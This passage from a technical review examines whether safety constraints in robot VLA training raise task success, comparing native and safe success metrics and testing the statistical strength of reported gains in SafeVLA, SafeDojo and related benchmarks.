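SafeDojo's multiplier has too little time to adapt, so its starting value matters more than it should in an adaptive method. Each update changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the difference between the predicted cost and the budget of 0.2. The final policy's predicted cost was about 0.1. At that cost, the multiplier would fall by 0.005 per update and take 40 updates to go from 0.2 to zero. Training lasted 20 to 100 updates, and for much of that time the constraint behaved like a fixed penalty whose size the developers chose.

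They chose an initial weight of 0.2, the best value in this test, and the same 74% is the task's score in the main results. So they tuned the method on one of the 16 tasks that make up its Level I average. With a weight of 0.1, SafeDojo would have done worse than WMPO on this task. If nothing else had changed, its Level I average would have been 1.75 points lower, almost half its lead over WMPO.

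### Comparing the studies

The table below collects the comparisons between safety training and a task-only method. All changes are in percentage points of native success.

| Safety training | Task-only comparison | What matches | Change in native success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, standard | FLaRe | Start and reward; FLaRe had at least as many steps | ObjNav +4.3, PickUp +1.6, Fetch +3.2 |
| SafeVLA, augmented | FLaRe | Task reward and test tasks | ObjNav +2.7, PickUp +1.6, Fetch +6.8 |
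| SafeVLA, PID | FLaRe | Task reward and test tasks | ObjNav +3.7, PickUp −5.0, Fetch +3.0 |
| FLaRe-RS (fixed penalty) | FLaRe | Start | ObjNav −7.2, PickUp +0.6, Fetch −15.5 |
| SafeVLA's method on SafeLIBERO | PPO | Start | Level I +0.1, Level II +4.4 |
| SafeVLA's method on physical arms | PPO | Start | +4 (2 more successes in 50 trials) |
| SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO | WMPO | Start | Level I +3.9, Level II +1.3 |
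| SafeDojo on physical arms | WMPO | Start | +24 (12 more successes in 50 trials) |
| ShieldVLA | None | – | Not reported |

In simulation, every method with an adjustable multiplier scored higher on average than the task-only method it was compared with, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. Some still did worse on individual sets of tasks, by up to 11 points for SafeVLA's method on the Level I long tasks and 5.5 points for SafeDojo on the Level I Goal suite. Safety training does not reliably help with long tasks either. SafeVLA gained on Safety-Fetch and SafeDojo gained on the Level I long tasks, but the fixed penalty and SafeVLA's method on SafeLIBERO both lost more than 10 points on long tasks.

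These gains are small enough that better task-only training could cancel them. On Safety-Fetch, FLaRe fell short of what its network could do, and PPO barely improved on its starting model. To find out whether the constraint itself raises task success, researchers would have to tune the task-only policy as thoroughly as the constrained one, over the same range of learning rates and update sizes, and choose both checkpoints using houses that aren't in the final test.

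## Success metrics that already count safety

On the Safety-CHORES navigation task, SafeVLA's method succeeded in 86.5% of episodes according to Zhang and colleagues, but in only 59% according to Tayal and Nambi. The two policies had almost the same average safety cost, so the success rates most likely differ because Tayal and Nambi don't count an episode as a success if it includes a safety violation. If so, and if the two policies were equally good, about a third of the successes Zhang and colleagues reported included a violation.

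### Native success, safe success and the gap between them

Let $S$ be the native success rate, which ignores violations. The safe success rate, $S_{\text{safe}}$, is the share in which it reaches the goal and breaks no rule. The success-but-unsafe rate, $B$, is the share in which it reaches the goal and breaks at least one. Every success is either safe or unsafe, so

$$S_{\text{safe}}=S-B.$$

Writing $u=B/S$ for the unsafe share of successes gives

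$$S_{\text{safe}}=S\,(1-u).$$

Suppose safety training lowers native success from 90% to 84% and the unsafe share of successes from 40% to 10%. Safe success then rises by 21.6 percentage points, from $0.90\times 0.60=54\%$ to $0.84\times 0.90=75.6\%$, even though the robot fails more often. With the unsafe share at 10%, native success could drop to 60% before safe success fell back to 54%. If a paper reported only safe success, readers could therefore miss a loss of up to 30 points in native success.

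Some benchmarks end the episode at the first collision and record a failure. For a policy that has finished training, the resulting success rate equals safe success, as long as episodes also end when the robot reaches its goal. Under both measures, the robot behaves the same up to the first violation, and any episode with a violation counts as a failure. But ending the episode at a violation hides whether the robot would have gone on to finish the task. If violations end a share $V$ of episodes, native success could be anything from $S_{\text{safe}}$ to $S_{\text{safe}}+V$.

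### Adding safety rules to familiar tasks

*SafeVLA-Bench* measures the gap between the two rates on tasks that developers already use. It checks recorded runs against safety rules, using tasks from LIBERO, the tabletop benchmark from which SafeLIBERO derives, and RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The tasks, starting states and success tests are unchanged, so the native success rates remain comparable with published ones.

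The rules cover eight kinds of violation. Three are contact forces above 200 newtons: between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and in any contact. The others are moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, letting it slip 2 cm in the gripper, exceeding a joint's torque limit, and touching the robot's own arm. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle.

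Eighteen policies ran 800 episodes each on LIBERO, and nine ran 900 each on RoboCasa-365. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies had native success rates above 90%; thirteen of these were trained by imitation and two by reinforcement learning.

 

Even these fifteen policies broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes included a violation. Subtracting the success-but-unsafe rate from native success gives the safe success rates for a selection of policies:

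| Benchmark and policy | Native success | Success but unsafe | Safe success (own calculation) | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% | 22.6% |
| LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 24.0% | 70.2% | 28.0% |
| LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% | 22.4% |
| LIBERO, VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 17.0% | 80.6% | 18.0% |
| RoboCasa-365, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 20.0% | 23.1% | 48.0% |
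| RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 49.9% |

OpenVLA-7B has the lowest success-but-unsafe rate of the LIBERO policies, largely because it succeeds less often. Safe success can also rise without any improvement in safety. Of the two kitchen policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has almost twice the safe success rate of GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 because it is better at the tasks. It breaks a rule in slightly more episodes, and about the same share of its successes, 46%, are unsafe.

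Across the 18,000 episodes in which policies faced matching starting conditions, 58% of failures and 22% of successes contained a violation. The gap was much wider on LIBERO (56% against 19%) than on RoboCasa-365 (57% against 46%) (own calculation from average rates, using all nine kitchen policies). As with FLaRe, part of the gap may be due to failed episodes running longer.

### Why the most successful policy is often not the safest

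*SafeVLA-Bench* compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of policy pairs in which the more successful policy is also the safer one, minus the share in which it isn't. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

Tau between success and safety is 0.53 when all suites are pooled. Much of that comes from differences in task difficulty, since the kitchen tasks lower both success and safety. Within a suite, tau is only 0.34, which means the more successful policy is also the safer one in about two thirds of pairs, ignoring ties, compared with half by chance. The most successful policy was also the safest in two of the five suites.

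Success rates near 100% make policies hard to tell apart. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ and VLA-Adapter both succeed in 99.0% of episodes, but their safe success rates are 75.5% and 91.5%. Most of the difference comes from bystander objects, which $\pi_{0.5}$ displaces by more than 5 mm in 23.5% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 7.5%.

In RoboCasa-365's task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success of every policy broke a rule, so the safe success rate is zero regardless of how often a policy moves the object. The policies may not have found a gentle way to do it, or the task may require contact that the rules forbid, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. On three other tasks, every policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes.

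Safe success also depends on the thresholds. On RoboCasa-365, average native success is 54.6% regardless of the safety rules, while average safe success is 15.9% with a force limit of 100 newtons, 29.5% at 200 and 40.8% at 500 (own calculation from the published rates). Moderate changes to the thresholds affect the ranking of policies less than they affect these averages, but a gain of a few points in safe success could depend heavily on the thresholds chosen.

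Many of the force violations are also very brief. Counting only those that last at least two control steps, or a tenth of a second, removes 64% of them on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The simulator's force estimates for such short impacts are uncertain. But in a small trial on a physical arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, so unsafe successes aren't only a product of simulation.

A yes-or-no rule treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, so *SafeVLA-Bench* also scores the worst violation in each episode on a scale from 0 to 1. A contact at the 200-newton limit scores 0, and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. On RoboCasa-365, $\pi_0$ has the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, but the highest average severity. It succeeds in only 32.4% of episodes, which limits how many unsafe successes it can have, while the severity score also includes its failures.

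### One training run, two verdicts

A preference-training study in *SafeVLA-Bench* shows that the choice of metric can reverse the conclusion about real training. The researchers recorded 1,600 attempts by $\pi_{0.5}$ at the LIBERO Spatial tasks. From these they built 607 pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, with the same starting state. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred behaviour more probable relative to the alternative. They tested the result on 200 episodes with starting states that didn't occur in training.

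| Policy | Native success | Success but unsafe | Safe success (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ before DPO | 99.5% | 14.5% | 85.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ after DPO, mean of three training seeds | 98.7% | 8.2% | 90.5% |

Safety training lowered native success by 0.8 percentage points but raised safe success by 5.5 points. Over the 200 test episodes, the robot reached its goal one or two fewer times on average, but did so safely 11 more times.

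The study could hardly have found a gain in native success, because $\pi_{0.5}$ started at 99.5%. Both attempts in each training pair had also reached the goal, so the pairs contained no information about how to succeed more often. A policy that fails half the time would be a better test of whether learning to avoid violations also prevents failures.

The starting figure of 85.0% is uncertain. In the main benchmark, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a safe success rate of 75.5% on the same suite. If both tests used the same version of the model, changing the set of starting states affected safe success more than the training did.

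### When a collision ends the episode

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends an episode at the first safety violation and counts the episode as a failure. Its "success rate" is therefore a safe success rate, although it has the same name as LIBERO's native measure.

Cui and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on either 50 or 500 collision-free demonstrations per task and tested it in scenes where it had to avoid a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. With more demonstrations, success rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. They describe this as a joint improvement in task performance and safety.

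Much of the gain in success may be the fall in collisions, counted a second time. If collisions were the only violations, the robot succeeded in 56.0% of its collision-free episodes with 50 demonstrations and 57.0% with 500. If that share had stayed at 56.0%, the lower collision rate alone would have raised success by 1.5 points to 50.4%, compared with the actual gain of 2.4 points.

Native success was between 48.9% and 61.6% with 50 demonstrations and between 51.3% and 61.3% with 500, so it may have fallen by as much as 10.3 points or risen by as much as 12.4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a safety constraint, because both policies learned only from safe demonstrations and differed in how many they had.

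Even a success rate that penalizes collisions can rise when the robot collides more. In a separate test among tabletop clutter, varying the robot's starting pose raised success from 58.0% to 60.3%, although collisions rose from 2.7% to 4.7%. Most failures in these tests happened because the robot hesitated or moved back and forth until time ran out, reached a position it couldn't continue from, or picked up the wrong object, rather than because of collisions.

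### Safer ways of doing the same task

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) reports task completion and safe completion separately. Its simulator gives each object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, heat or liquid damages the object. In the training experiments, a completion counts as safe if every object's health stays above 95.

A robot's native success rate can be much higher than its safe success rate, which counts only successful episodes without damage. Nvidia's GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but succeeded without damage in 4%. It moved an object from the counter into a microwave in 20% of episodes, and none of those successes caused damage. Ranking the two tasks by safe success instead of native success therefore reverses their order.

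Balaji and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for damage:

| Task | Comparison policy | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | Imitation-trained starting policy | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | Imitation-trained starting policy | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | Task-only reinforcement learning | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

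These gains are large, but they are not in native success. The policy that moved the cup already completed the task every time before the extra training, so the entire 80-point gain came from making unsafe successes safe. On the cereal-box task, the task reward stayed about level during training while damage fell.

Of the three tasks, only the plate task has a reinforcement learning baseline trained on the task reward alone. That policy learned to drop the plate, which brought it to the target quickly. Dropping it counted as success under the task reward, so the problem was detectable only with a measure that included damage. Adding the penalty led to gentler placement.

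A test on a physical arm gave a similar result. One policy learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the damage scores, and the other learned from a set that excluded damaging episodes. In 20 trials each, the first policy completed 14 tasks, 1 of them safely, and the second completed 15, 13 of them safely. Selecting safer demonstrations clearly changed how the robot worked, but one extra completion is no evidence that it got better at finishing tasks.

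### Learning the task from safe demonstrations

Training on safe demonstrations can also raise safe success simply because the demonstrations teach the task. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on 200 simulated household tasks with rules such as closing a jar before lifting it. Violations never end an episode, so the researchers can report both native and safe success. Each fine-tuned policy broke a rule in 6% to 21% of its successes.

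Fine-tuning on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task without a violation raised average safe success from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the VLA. But the models had completed at most 1.8% of tasks before fine-tuning, which left little room for safe successes, so most of the gain must have come from learning to do the tasks. Measuring the contribution of safety would require training the same models on equally many successful demonstrations without removing the unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues note that their training imitates successful behaviour and doesn't explicitly optimize safety.

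For one model, SmolVLA, safe success rose while the robot broke rules in more than twice as many episodes, 37.3% compared with 16.8% before. The explanation is that the untrained robot often did nothing. Peng and colleagues call an episode engaged once the robot touches an object relevant to the task, and they split the violation rate accordingly:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}).$$

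Fine-tuning made SmolVLA less likely to break a rule once it engaged, but it engaged so much more often that total violations rose. For $\pi_{0.5}$, engagement also rose, from 41% to 84%, but the share of engaged episodes with a violation fell from 54% to 21%, which was enough to lower the overall violation rate from 22.3% to 17.5%.

Safe success can therefore look reliable for reasons that have little to do with safety. Across twelve combinations of policy, task and test condition, Peng and colleagues found that simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.91 for native success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Simulation predicted how the policies compared on safe success, probably in large part because it predicted how they compared on task completion.

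### What a user wants and what the claim needs

Peng and colleagues use safe success as their main metric because a robot can get full marks for native success even if it knocks over a glass on its way to the goal, and a perfect safety rate if it never moves. Someone choosing a household robot would have good reason to prefer the policy with 84% native and 75.6% safe success to the one with 90% and 54%.

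A rise in safe success can't show that safety helps the robot do its task, because fewer violations raise that metric by definition. This applies to SafeDojo's headline gain and VLA-Stem's results with obstacles, which both use safe success rates. AEGIS and *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* report task success separately from collision avoidance, so the metric alone can't explain their gains.

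If the real task is to fetch a glass without breaking anything, native success arguably measures the wrong thing, and a constraint can improve task performance even when training is perfect. In the earlier example with two routes, assuming collisions are equally common in successful and failed episodes, the short route has 90% native success and collisions in 30% of episodes, so its safe success rate is 63%. The safe route, with 85% and 2%, reaches 83.3%. The policy with the highest native success within the 5% collision budget mixes the two routes and has a safe success rate of about 81.1%. That is 18 points higher than the best task-only policy, which always takes the short route.

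This doesn't contradict the smaller-set argument, because the task-only policy was trained for a different goal from the one tested. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object without a collision would always take the safe route and score 83.3%, higher than the constrained policy. If safe success is the goal, a constrained method has to beat that baseline.

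## Test size, random seeds and selective reporting

SafeVLA's lead of about 3 percentage points over FLaRe could easily be due to chance. A standard significance test on the 543 test scenes gives a p-value of about 0.2, without accounting for variation between training runs. Confirming a gain this small would take thousands of test episodes and several training runs per method.

### A lead of 17 successes

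Across all 543 scenes, SafeVLA succeeded in about 81.3% of episodes and FLaRe in 78.2%. If each episode is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.813\times 0.187+0.782\times 0.218}{543}}\approx 0.024.$$

This is roughly how much the measured difference would vary if Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on new scenes. SafeVLA's lead is only about 1.3 times as large, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about one test out of five. The individual tasks give even weaker evidence (own calculations, in percentage points):

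| Task | Scenes | SafeVLA's lead | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 200 | 4.3 | −2.8 to 11.4 | 0.24 |
| Safety-PickUp | 171 | 1.6 | −4.1 to 7.3 | 0.59 |
| Safety-Fetch | 172 | 3.2 | −7.0 to 13.4 | 0.54 |
| All scenes | 543 | 3.1 | −1.7 to 7.9 | 0.20 |

SafeVLA leads on all three tasks, but that would happen one time in eight if each lead were a coin toss.

Pooling the scenes also ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools robot results in the same way and acknowledges that this treats outcomes from different tasks as interchangeable. Comparing the policies within each task and then combining the differences gives a p-value of 0.18, so pooling has little effect here.

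The paper also describes a Bayesian alternative, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. Applied to SafeVLA and FLaRe, it gives a probability of about 90% that SafeVLA's trained network is better than FLaRe's on scenes like these, which is still well short of the usual standard of evidence.

The same data support the weaker claim that SafeVLA maintained task success, since the interval excludes a loss of more than 1.7 points. They are also enough to detect larger effects. FLaRe-RS, which uses a fixed penalty, scored 7.4 points below FLaRe on the same scenes (p ≈ 0.005).

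These calculations assume one episode per scene, but some of the published rates would then imply fractional numbers of successes. FLaRe's 82.2% on Safety-ObjNav would be 164.4 successes in 200 scenes. SafeVLA's rates would be 158.7 successes in 171 scenes on Safety-PickUp and 109.6 in 172 on Safety-Fetch. The true standard error could be somewhat smaller if Zhang and colleagues averaged several test runs, and would be larger if they left out some episodes.

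### Comparing the policies scene by scene

A paired test could give a clearer answer from the same episodes. Some houses are easy for both policies and some are too hard for either, and these scenes reveal nothing about which policy is better. McNemar's test ignores them and counts only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If SafeVLA alone succeeded in $b$ scenes and FLaRe alone in $c$, the test statistic is

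$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The published rates imply that $b-c$ is about 17, but they don't determine $b+c$. If the two policies succeeded and failed independently within each task, they would disagree on about 159 scenes, and $z$ would be 1.35. If they disagreed on only 75, with SafeVLA alone succeeding on 46 and FLaRe alone on 29, $z$ would be 1.96 and SafeVLA's lead would just reach the 5% threshold. An exact version of the test is stricter, and the lead would reach the threshold only if they disagreed on no more than about 65.

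The calculation needs a record of which policy succeeded in which scene. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) argues that, for robot benchmarks in general, a table of individual successes and failures matters more for testing significance than reproducing a published average to the last decimal. It recommends that researchers release these outcomes along with their checkpoints, random seeds and starting states. For SafeVLA and FLaRe, a file with 543 rows and two columns would be enough.

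Pairing doesn't remove all random variation, because a policy can behave differently in the same scene. Many VLAs generate actions from random noise. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the effect by repeating the same kitchen test ten times with fixed scenes, and success fluctuated by 2 to 3%. SafeVLA has a different architecture and may vary less, but the result shows that two runs on identical scenes can differ by about as much as SafeVLA and FLaRe did.

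### How many episodes would be enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the constraint really adds 3 points, a test on 543 separate scenes per policy would find a significant difference only about 23% of the time. For the customary 80%, each policy would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.81\times 0.19+0.78\times 0.22)}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}800$$

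episodes, about five times as many as SafeVLA had. With 543, a test has 80% power only for a difference of about 7 points. A paired test can be much more efficient. If the policies disagreed on 10% of scenes, about 870 scenes would be enough.

Statistically significant gains in small tests also tend to be overestimates. With 543 scenes per policy, only a lead of at least 4.8 points would be significant. If the true gain were 3 points, every significant result in SafeVLA's favour would overstate it by at least 60%. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will make safety constraints look more helpful than they are.

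Current guidance on test size mostly concerns differences larger than 3 points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences smaller than 10%. Near a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval for each rate is about ±10 points with 100 episodes, compared with ±30 points with 10. SafeVLA's tests meet this standard on every task but are far too small to resolve a 3-point difference.

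Researchers can run fewer episodes by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the false-positive rate, because each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a test that allows repeated checks while keeping the false-positive rate at a chosen level. It uses more episodes when two policies perform similarly and fewer when their performance differs widely.

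*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to other measures and reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests. Even with 70% fewer trials, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 840 episodes per policy. The paper also finds that measuring partial progress distinguishes policies faster than counting successes. But a constrained robot could make more progress on average without finishing more tasks, so a gain in progress wouldn't confirm SafeVLA's claim.

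### Training the same policy twice

All of these tests compare two trained networks, but the claim is about two training methods. Training involves random choices, such as which houses the robot visits and which actions it tries, so a run with a different random seed produces a different policy even if nothing else changes. Zhang and colleagues give one success rate per method and task, without a confidence interval or any measure of how much the rate varies between training runs.

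Other robot studies have measured this variation. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained kitchen policies with several image encoders, using three seeds for each. With one encoder, success ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, a spread larger than SafeVLA's lead. With another, it varied by less than half a point. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the standard deviation over five seeds was at most 0.7 points.

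*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) shows how repeated training can confirm even a very small difference. It compares two VLA designs whose scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points. In the original runs, one design led by 0.8 points. When both were trained with five seeds, the same design led every time, by 0.5 to 1.7 points and by 1.1 on average. The five leads are consistent enough that a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006 (own calculation), although the average lead is only about a third of SafeVLA's.

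If the success rate varies between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each method has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{0.024^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}.$$

With one run of each method, plausible values of $\sigma$ give the following results for SafeVLA's lead:

| Variation between runs, $\sigma$ | Standard error of the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 points | 0.20 |
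| 0.7 points | 2.6 points | 0.24 |
| 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 0.34 |

More test scenes shrink only the first term under the square root. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points and one training run per method, a 3-point lead would have a p-value of about 0.16 even with unlimited test scenes. Detecting it with 80% power would take five or six training runs of each method and enough test scenes to make the first term small. These values of $\sigma$ are only a guide, because they come from other models and training methods.

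### Three variants and two figures for one task

SafeVLA's average gain over FLaRe ranges from 0.6 points with the PID variant to 3.7 points with the augmented variant. Even the augmented variant's pooled gain has a p-value of 0.13.

The averages of the three constrained variants have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Test noise alone would produce about 1.6 points if the variants were equally good and their results independent, so the scores give little reason to think one variant completes more tasks than another. They also can't replace repeated runs of a single method, because each variant changes the training algorithm.

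The March 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper also reports two different figures for SafeVLA's success on Safety-PickUp, 92.8% in one table and 91.5% in another. The difference is only about two episodes out of 171, but the lower figure would reduce SafeVLA's lead on this task from 1.6 points to 0.3, or about half an episode, and its average lead over the three tasks from 3.0 points to 2.6.

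### Choosing the best result

A study that reports only its best run can make a loss look like a gain. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports every seed of its preference-training experiment, which makes it possible to see how this could happen. The starting model's success rate was 99.5%. After safety training, the three seeds reached 100.0%, 97.0% and 99.0% on the 200 test episodes, an average of 98.7%. The first seed alone would suggest that safety training raised success by 0.5 percentage points.

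The best seed's apparent improvement over the starting model is a single episode. *SafeVLA-Bench* lists nine fine-tuned policies on this test, including one control trained without safety labels. Only the best seed beat the starting model. Two policies tied with the starting model, and six did worse.

Choosing methods or budgets by test score inflates the result, just as choosing checkpoints that way does. Suppose three methods are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 1.6 points, about the same as SafeVLA's. The highest of three independent scores averages 1.4 points above the true rate. With five methods, the excess is 1.9 points. If the baseline has only one run, the whole excess looks like an improvement over the baseline.

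When researchers select results for a new method and its baseline in the same way, much of the selection bias cancels in the comparison. *JEPA Policy* (2026) reports the best of 30 checkpoint evaluations for both its method and its baseline. The baseline averaged 77.4% under that rule and 62.5% with the last checkpoint. But the new method's lead stayed between 4.7 and 5.6 points under three rules that did not select checkpoints by their scores.

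Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have simply picked their highest success rates. They made the standard multiplier their main method although the augmented variant had a higher average, and they kept the 20% budget although the 50% budget scored slightly higher on Safety-ObjNav. But they justify the 20% budget by its balance of safety and success, and a choice based on test results can still favour a lucky run. The budget comparison is also too small to support firm conclusions, since even the 50% budget's 4.6-point lead over FLaRe has a p-value of 0.20.

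Making such choices on separate scenes would avoid the bias. For example, *SafeVLA-Bench* split each task's 50 starting states into 20 for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing.

Comparing several methods with one baseline also calls for a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction, a common rule, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For SafeVLA's three variants against FLaRe, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and none of the variants comes close to meeting it.

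### Reporting practice in robotics

Robot research often omits statistical analysis. *PhAIL* (2026) examined 13 papers that tested VLAs on physical robots and found that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition. The one exception it found was an evaluation of large behaviour models (LBMs), which used 50 physical or 200 simulated trials per condition and corrected for multiple comparisons.

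Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands gave the number of trials behind a success rate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an audit of LIBERO in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

*SafeDojo*'s simulated comparisons of safety training with task-only training show how much these practices affect the evidence on task success. In the Level II scenes, SafeVLA's method had a success rate 4.4 points higher than task-only PPO. Assuming the benchmark's usual 50 episodes per scenario, the p-value is about 0.08. Over both levels, the lead is 2.3 points and the p-value is about 0.2, similar to SafeVLA's original result.

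On physical arms, SafeVLA's method had only two more successes than PPO in 50 trials. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.8 for this difference. SafeDojo's method had 38 successes to WMPO's 26, with a p-value of about 0.02. But WoVR had 33, and the p-value for that comparison is about 0.4.
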